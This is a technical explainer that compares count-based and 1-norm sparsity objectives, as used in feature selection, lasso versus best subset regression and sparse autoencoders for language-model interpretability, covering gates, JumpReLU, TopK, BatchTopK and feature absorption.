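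Random gates also remove the advantage of half-open masks. In the earlier example with the score $\sqrt{s_1} + \sqrt{s_2}$ and a budget of 1, two half-open mask values scored 1.41. Two gates that are each fully open half the time score 1 on average, the same as one gate that is always open.

The difficulty is that gradient estimates for on-off variables are very noisy. Hard concrete gates therefore replace each switch with a continuous random number, stretched slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cut off at both ends, so that exact zeros and ones still occur. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* uses a simpler version based on normal noise:

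$$z_i = \max(0, \min(1, \mu_i + \epsilon_i)), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Training adjusts $\mu_i$. Gate $i$ is at least partly open with probability $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma)$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities. After training, the method removes the noise and keeps the features with $\mu_i > 0$.

Every gate starts at $\mu_i = 0.5$. If $\sigma$ is also 0.5, each gate is at first partly open in 68% of draws, so the network can again benefit from receiving a little of many features. On artificial data, the gates all settled at 0 or 1 by the end of training. When signals are weak, training that long can overfit, so the paper recommends stopping early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5. It also reports that hard concrete gates select noticeably different features from run to run, which it attributes to their heavier-tailed noise. This variation is a serious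 drawback for an explanation, though it matters less when the aim is only to shrink a network.

### Gated SAEs and JumpReLU

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, one number determines whether a latent is active and how strong it is, so the 1-norm penalty affects both. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separate the two in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A gate value determines whether the latent is active, and a second value gives its strength. The 1-norm penalty applies only to the gate values. It still shrinks them, but the reconstruction uses them just to select the active latents.

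The gate is an on-off step, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. An auxiliary loss therefore trains the gate values to reconstruct the input on their own, through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training update then takes 50% more compute, but total training time usually rises by less because much of it is spent running the language model.

In the same paper, the researchers tested whether removing shrinkage is enough by freezing an ordinary 1-norm autoencoder and learning only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. Most of the gain came from better encoder and decoder directions, which correcting the activations afterward can't improve.

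JumpReLU uses a single value for each latent and a learned threshold $\theta$. Below the threshold the activation is zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged. Suppose a latent's value is 3 when a concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent. A ReLU encoder applies soft thresholding, so to set the 0.4 to zero it has to subtract 0.4 from every value, which reduces the 3 to 2.6. JumpReLU applies hard thresholding, so with a threshold of 0.5 it returns 3 and 0.

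Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train JumpReLU with a penalty on the actual number of active latents. For a single input, a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because a higher threshold switches off the latent on the few inputs where its value lies just above $\theta$. The slope is

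$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid \text{value} = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $I_i$ measures how much the error rises when latent $i$ switches off and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of its values at the threshold. Training raises the threshold as long as the borderline activations reduce the error by less than $\lambda$.

Few values fall exactly on the threshold, so training computes a surrogate gradient from those within a narrow window around it. A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy, and one that is too wide biases it. The researchers settled on a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean square of 1. Getting a particular number of active latents requires training several autoencoders with different values of $\lambda$. JumpReLU and TopK also produce more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. These latents tend to be harder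 to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK fixes the number of active latents for each input, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adopted it for language models to avoid shrinkage and to set the number of active latents directly.

TopK limits the count exactly, but it may choose the wrong latents because it ranks the encoder's outputs and never compares sets. If the encoder scored each direction by its dot product with the input, the three features in Zhao and Yu's example would score 2, 3 and 3.33, and TopK with $k = 2$ would keep features 2 and 3. A trained encoder can learn better weights, but when there are more directions than dimensions, no single-layer encoder is right for every sparse input.

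TopK also uses the same number of latents for a simple input as for a complicated one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. Suppose a batch has two tokens, with activations 5, 4 and 3 for the first and 2, 1 and 0.5 for the second. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps two activations for each token, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In the paper's tests, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80.

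*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to using a separate penalty strength for each input, while BatchTopK uses one for the whole batch. TopK is therefore closer to the form of the original problem that limits the number of features in each explanation, and BatchTopK is closer to the form that adds a fixed penalty for each feature.

During BatchTopK training, whether a latent is active depends on the other inputs in the batch, which would make no sense in an explanation. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with one fixed threshold, the average of the smallest activation kept in each batch. The autoencoder then works like JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent, and the average number of active latents on new data is no longer guaranteed to be exactly $k$. Both designs usually need an auxiliary loss to keep latents from dying.

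### p-annealing

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a 2024 paper on models that play board games, introduced p-annealing. This method replaces the 1-norm with the sum of the activations raised to a power $p$, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero during training. As $p$ falls, each nonzero activation's contribution moves towards 1, so the penalty approaches the count. When $p$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the contribution of an activation of 3 drops from 3 to 1.12, and that of an activation of 0.1 rises from 0.1 to 0.79.

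The penalty's slope also changes in the right way, because it is steeper for small activations than for large ones, as in the adaptive lasso. At $p = 0.1$ it is 0.79 for the activation of 0.1 and 0.04 for the activation of 3, which hardly shrinks any more. The problem becomes less convex as $p$ falls, so the result depends on the solution that the 1-norm reached at the start. The finished autoencoder has the same form as an ordinary one and takes no extra compute to run.

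p-annealing does not prevent dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that about 27% of latents never fired in autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model. They reduced this to almost zero by requiring the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and its direction to equal 1.

### Designs in use in 2026

Recent papers mostly fix the number of active latents. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid the shrinkage caused by the 1-norm. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, and so does *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for features linked to virulence in proteins.

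Researchers still use sparsity penalties. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds two to TopK autoencoders for image models and applies them before the ranking. Brzozowski and Chung train 1-norm autoencoders alongside TopK and BatchTopK ones.

### Checking an existing 1-norm answer

Someone who already has a set of features from the lasso can test it without starting again. The quickest check is to refit the weights and drop any feature whose weight falls to about zero. It also helps to compare the set's error with that of a much larger set, since a big difference suggests that the smaller set is missing something.

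The next check is to swap each selected feature for each unselected one, one at a time, and refit. For 10 features out of 100, this takes 900 small fits. If any swap lowers the error, the lasso's set was not the best of its size. If no swap lowers it, a set that differs in several features may still be better.

Stability selection repeats the lasso on random halves of the data to show which choices depend on chance, as long as near-duplicates count as one feature. For LIME or ContextCite, drawing new altered inputs is even better. But a stable choice can still be wrong. In nearly every random half of Zhao and Yu's 1,000 observations, feature 3 would again enter first.

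An exact search over a short list can catch such stable errors. The list should include every feature that appeared on the lasso path down to a small $\lambda$ or in any of the repeated runs, plus any features strongly correlated with them. With 30 candidates, there are about 174,000 sets of up to five features, which a computer fitting a million sets per second can check in a fifth of a second. The result is optimal only within the list. If the list came from the lasso at $\lambda = 1$, for example, it would lack feature 1, so the search could not select it. Bertsimas and colleagues similarly limit the search to weights near a good candidate, and their proof holds only inside that region.

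Near-best feature sets are also worth keeping. Liu and Lodi's solver can list every set whose objective is within a chosen percentage of the best, by discarding part of the search only when its lower bound exceeds that margin. If several quite different sets fit almost equally well, the explainer cannot tell from the data which of them the model uses, and needs new inputs on which their predictions differ.

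## Is the exact count always the better objective?

The exact count is not always the better objective. When data are noisy, the lasso often predicts better than best subset selection, because shrinkage limits the harm from chance correlations. In sparse autoencoders, a strict limit on the number of active latents can make a wrong dictionary fit better than the right one. Some errors of 1-norm methods therefore come from substituting the 1-norm for the count, and others come from the goal of sparsity. An error comes from the goal if minimising the count exactly would produce it too, and from the substitution if it would not.

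### Strong and weak signals

In the simulations of Bertsimas and colleagues, best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) repeated the comparison with weaker signals, as measured by the signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is the variance due to the true features divided by the variance of the noise, so at a ratio of 1 even the true model explains only half of the target's variance. Bertsimas and colleagues had used ratios between about 2 and 10. Hastie and colleagues consider such values rare in noisy observational data, where explaining 20% of the variance may be typical, and tested ratios from 0.05 to 6.

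Each method was tuned on separate validation data and scored by its error on new data. The table shows where the error of best subset selection fell below that of the lasso. The exact figures are for a correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring features.

| Observations | Features | Relevant features | Ratio above which best subset selection wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1.22 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.42 |
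| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | often none up to 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | often none up to 6 |

A relaxed lasso, which averages the lasso's weights with the refitted ones, matched or beat the other methods in nearly all cases. It kept the shrinkage when the signal was weak and removed most of it when the signal was strong. Forward stepwise selection did about as well as best subset selection. The methods differed little in the share of variance they explained, so Hastie and colleagues favour whichever is easy to compute. With 500 observations and 100 features, the lasso path took 0.009 seconds to compute, while best subset selection took about two hours.

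The results for 1,000 features may be unfair to best subset selection. The solver had three minutes for each subset size and proved its answer optimal for fewer than two of the 50 sizes tried. Hastie and colleagues also compared the methods on their predictions, and they note that comparing which features each method finds could give a different result. In the two smaller settings, the lasso's best predictions used many more features than were relevant, because its sparser solutions shrank the weights too much. A lasso tuned for prediction is therefore a poor guide to which features are relevant, even where it predicts best.

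### Why shrinkage helps when noise is high

Suppose a feature's true weight is 1 and noise gives its least-squares estimate a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error is then 1. Halving the estimate leaves out half of the true weight, which adds 0.25 to the error, but it cuts the part due to noise from 1 to 0.25, so the total falls to 0.5. If the true weight is 5, halving the estimate raises the error from 1 to 6.5.

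Selection adds to the problem because it favours features that look important because of noise. In *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017) point out that if no feature is relevant, best subset selection picks the worst possible set of its size for prediction. Any nonzero prediction is then an error, and the set that fits the noise best makes the largest errors.

For example, suppose the estimates for 100 uncorrelated features are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate is typically about 2.7. A best subset of one feature keeps that whole estimate, so its squared error is about 7, while a feature picked at random has an expected squared error of 1. The lasso picks the same feature, but a second feature enters once the first one's weight reaches the gap between the two largest estimates, which is typically about 0.3. The lasso's squared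 error with one feature therefore stays near 0.1.

Hastie and colleagues describe this difference using degrees of freedom, which measure how closely a fit follows the noise. At a fixed $\lambda$, the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the average number of features it selects. In the example, the best subset of one feature has more than seven degrees of freedom.

As a remedy, Mazumder and colleagues limit the number of features to $k$ and separately penalize the size of the weights. In a simulation with 40 observations and 60 features, five of them relevant, the lasso predicted best with 11 to 20 features on average. The combined method used fewer, and with weak signals it predicted about as well as the better of the lasso and ridge regression.

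Explaining a model usually involves less noise than studying people or markets. LIME and ContextCite query a model that mostly gives the same output for the same input, so the part of its behaviour that a linear fit can't express acts as the noise. If a linear fit can explain 90% of the variance, the signal-to-noise ratio is 9, which favours the exact count unless there are far more features than queries. If it can explain only 30%, the ratio is 0.43, and some shrinkage may help. Making more queries can also reduce the effect of noise.

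### The lasso's worst case

Tuning the penalty for each data set hides a weakness of the 1-norm. *A Risk Ratio Comparison of l0 and l1 Penalized Regression* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2018) compares the two penalties when features are orthogonal and the same penalty must be used for weights of any size. The comparison uses predictive risk, the expected squared difference between the fitted predictions and the true averages.

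Suppose again that noise gives each estimate a standard deviation of 1. With the count, a cutoff of 4 gives a risk of about 0.001 for an irrelevant feature and about 1 for a very strong one. The lasso needs a cutoff of about 2.7 to match the risk of 0.001, but it also shrinks every strong weight by 2.7, which raises the risk for a very strong feature to about 8. Lowering the cutoff to 1 reduces that risk to 2 but raises the risk for each irrelevant feature to 0.15, about 130 times the risk with the count.

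Johnson and colleagues say the lasso faces a "devil's choice" between shrinking coefficients too much and admitting too many false features. They prove that as the count penalty's cutoff rises, the lasso's worst-case risk grows without limit relative to the count penalty's, however $\lambda$ is chosen. By contrast, every lasso penalty has a matching count penalty whose risk is never more than about 1.8 times the lasso's.

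These theorems are compatible with the simulations. The lasso's worst case involves very strong weights, and Hastie and colleagues found that it does worse when signals are strong. The count does worse for weights near the cutoff, which are common when signals are weak. A factor of at most 1.8 is enough for the lasso to do better in those cases.

Because much of the lasso's extra risk comes from shrinkage, Johnson and colleagues suggest refitting every set on the lasso path and choosing among them with a penalty on the number of features. They tested this on 100 observations of 1,000 features, four of which were relevant. When the features were independent, the method chose four features and predicted better than any point on the lasso path. When every pair had a correlation of 0.64, it predicted about as well as the best lasso solution, which included around 50 more irrelevant features.

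### Probes that read a few neurons

An early comparison inside language models found little difference between the 1-norm and the count. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, which are small classifiers that use at most $k$ neurons to predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. They tested over 100 properties on seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

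One method trained a large probe with a 1-norm penalty and kept the $k$ neurons with the largest weights. Another solved the problem with an exact limit of $k$ neurons. A much simpler method kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property. All three methods then refitted the weights. The table shows the average F1 score on new data, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected.

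| Method | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 5 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm ranking | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact limit | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

The exact method was slightly more accurate than the 1-norm probe with one neuron and slightly less accurate with eight. However, it could choose only among the 50 neurons with the largest difference in averages, while the 1-norm probe could choose from 1,024. It also often reached its one-minute time limit when $k$ was large. The comparison therefore doesn't show what an unrestricted exact search would achieve. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the methods chose the same neurons, since even random neurons carry a good deal of information.

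Researchers have continued to use the 1-norm ranking. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) applied it to sparse autoencoder latents to find the ones that track a word's first letter.

### Fewer active latents than features

A limit on active latents removes shrinkage, but the limit can be too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines this case with two orthogonal features of strength 1. Feature 1 appears alone in 40% of inputs, both features appear in another 40%, and neither appears in the remaining 20%. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per input.

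| Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.83 × feature 1 + 0.55 × feature 2 | feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| feature 1 | equal blend of both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of one latent, the true dictionary can reproduce only one of the two features when both appear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep latent 2 fixed and show that tilting latent 1 towards feature 2 cuts the average error from 0.40 to 0.15. Changing latent 2 as well gives the dictionary in the last row of the table, which reproduces every input exactly even though no latent represents feature 2 alone. With a limit of two latents, the true dictionary also has zero error, so the error can't distinguish it from the wrong one.

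They also prove a general version for any number of orthogonal features. Suppose an input contains feature $i$ with strength $m_i$ and feature $j$ with strength $m_j$, and the limit admits latent $i$ but not latent $j$. If latent $i$ tilts towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, the error along these two features becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \epsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \epsilon^2},$$

which initially falls at the rate $2m_im_j$. On inputs where the limit doesn't exclude feature $j$, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, so the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

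The theorem applies to uncorrelated features too, because they sometimes appear together by chance. But in simulations with five features, the latents mixed only correlated ones. If two features tended not to appear together, a latent for one included a negative amount of the other. The difference between the theorem and the simulations may arise because the proof leaves out the constant offset that real autoencoders learn. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so only the correlated part is worth mixing in.

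A larger simulation had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. An autoencoder limited to an average of 11 active latents learned all the features correctly. With a limit of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the autoencoder's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their error at a given number of active latents, which here would lead them to reject the true dictionary.

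Setting the limit on active latents too high did less harm than setting it too low. With 18 active latents, many directions were still correct. Lowering the limit from 20 to 11 during training produced the right dictionary, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

### Are the limits too low in language models?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of mixing. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more similar, so the average similarity should rise when the limit on active latents is too low. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Average similarity rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and sparse probes for more than 100 tasks also worked best at about 200. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have fewer than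 100 active latents.

Two different measures gave a similar number in two models, which is fairly good evidence that common limits are too low. The exact number is less certain. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity barely changed over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out limits that are clearly wrong. There may be no single number that suits all latents, since at 750 some seemed purer and others more mixed. Accurate probes also show only that the latents are useful for recognising labelled concepts.

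If the right number of latents is about 200 per token, an accurate decomposition is too long for a person to read in full. A reader can look at only the strongest few, but that differs from training the autoencoder to use only a few, which changes what each latent means.

### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also favour wrong features when the limit isn't too low. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The specific latent's direction included about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's did, but the specific latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

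To test whether the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent mattered, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and switched the latent off. This had a large effect on the answer, but no significant effect once they had removed the component from the latent's direction. For this word, the specific latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the general latent would normally supply, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

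They reproduced it with four orthogonal features and a 1-norm penalty. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder learned all four. When feature 1 appeared only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing on those inputs, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of both directions.

Any penalty on activity favours this arrangement, because one latent is active instead of two. If the general feature has a strength of 0.2 and the specific one a strength of 3, the 1-norm falls by just 6%, but the number of active latents falls by half. Penalising the exact count can therefore encourage absorption more than penalising the 1-norm does. Absorption lowers the penalty without adding reconstruction error only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio, since a single direction can't otherwise reproduce both features exactly.

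Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Many of these came from Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their 1-norm. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents did not eliminate absorption.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, describes how a latent might fire on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. It also measures partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires but other latents represent part of the same feature. Missed inputs matter to an auditor who uses a latent to detect biased or deceptive behaviour, and they cannot be found by looking only at the inputs on which the latent fires.

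*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sparsity as a proxy for interpretability and lists other ways that pursuing it too far can fail. For example, a latent for punctuation may split into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting less harmful than absorption. They found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case L. These were easy to identify and could be more useful than a single latent.

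When the "short" feature absorbs the "starts with S" feature, the explanation loses no information about the input, because anyone who reads "short" knows that it starts with S. But the explanation omits a feature that the model uses. This is the same error as naming total pay in the lender example, and a better search for the smallest count would not correct it.

### Live latents and reconstruction

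Dead latents, by contrast, are a training error, because a limit on the number of latents per input doesn't require most of the dictionary to stay unused. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares TopK with an adaptive elastic net, which keeps the 1-norm but gives each latent its own penalty and adds a small penalty on squared activations. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 latents.

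| Active latents, approximately | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

With about 128 active latents, the elastic net had roughly 80,000 live latents and TopK had 26,000, but TopK reproduced the activations much better. Some of TopK's live latents were nearly identical to each other. The elastic net's directions were generally less similar, though its most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.989.

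The comparison probably exaggerates how many latents die in normal use of TopK, because neither method had the auxiliary loss that usually accompanies TopK to revive them. On Pythia 70M, the elastic net's advantage also depended on the number of active latents. It had more dead latents than TopK with about 16 active (6.6% against 2.3%) and fewer with about 128 active (3.1% against 12.0%).

It is also unclear why the elastic net keeps more latents alive. The elastic net is described in one part of the paper as penalising highly active latents more strongly, but its formula gives them the smallest penalties. The penalty on squared activations may be responsible, because it favours spreading activity over several similar latents.

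Neither column of the table shows which dictionary is closer to the features the model uses. A live latent can represent a mixture of features, and the simulations in *Sparse but Wrong* show that a wrong dictionary can explain more variance than the right one. The paper does not test whether people can interpret the latents and leaves that to future work.
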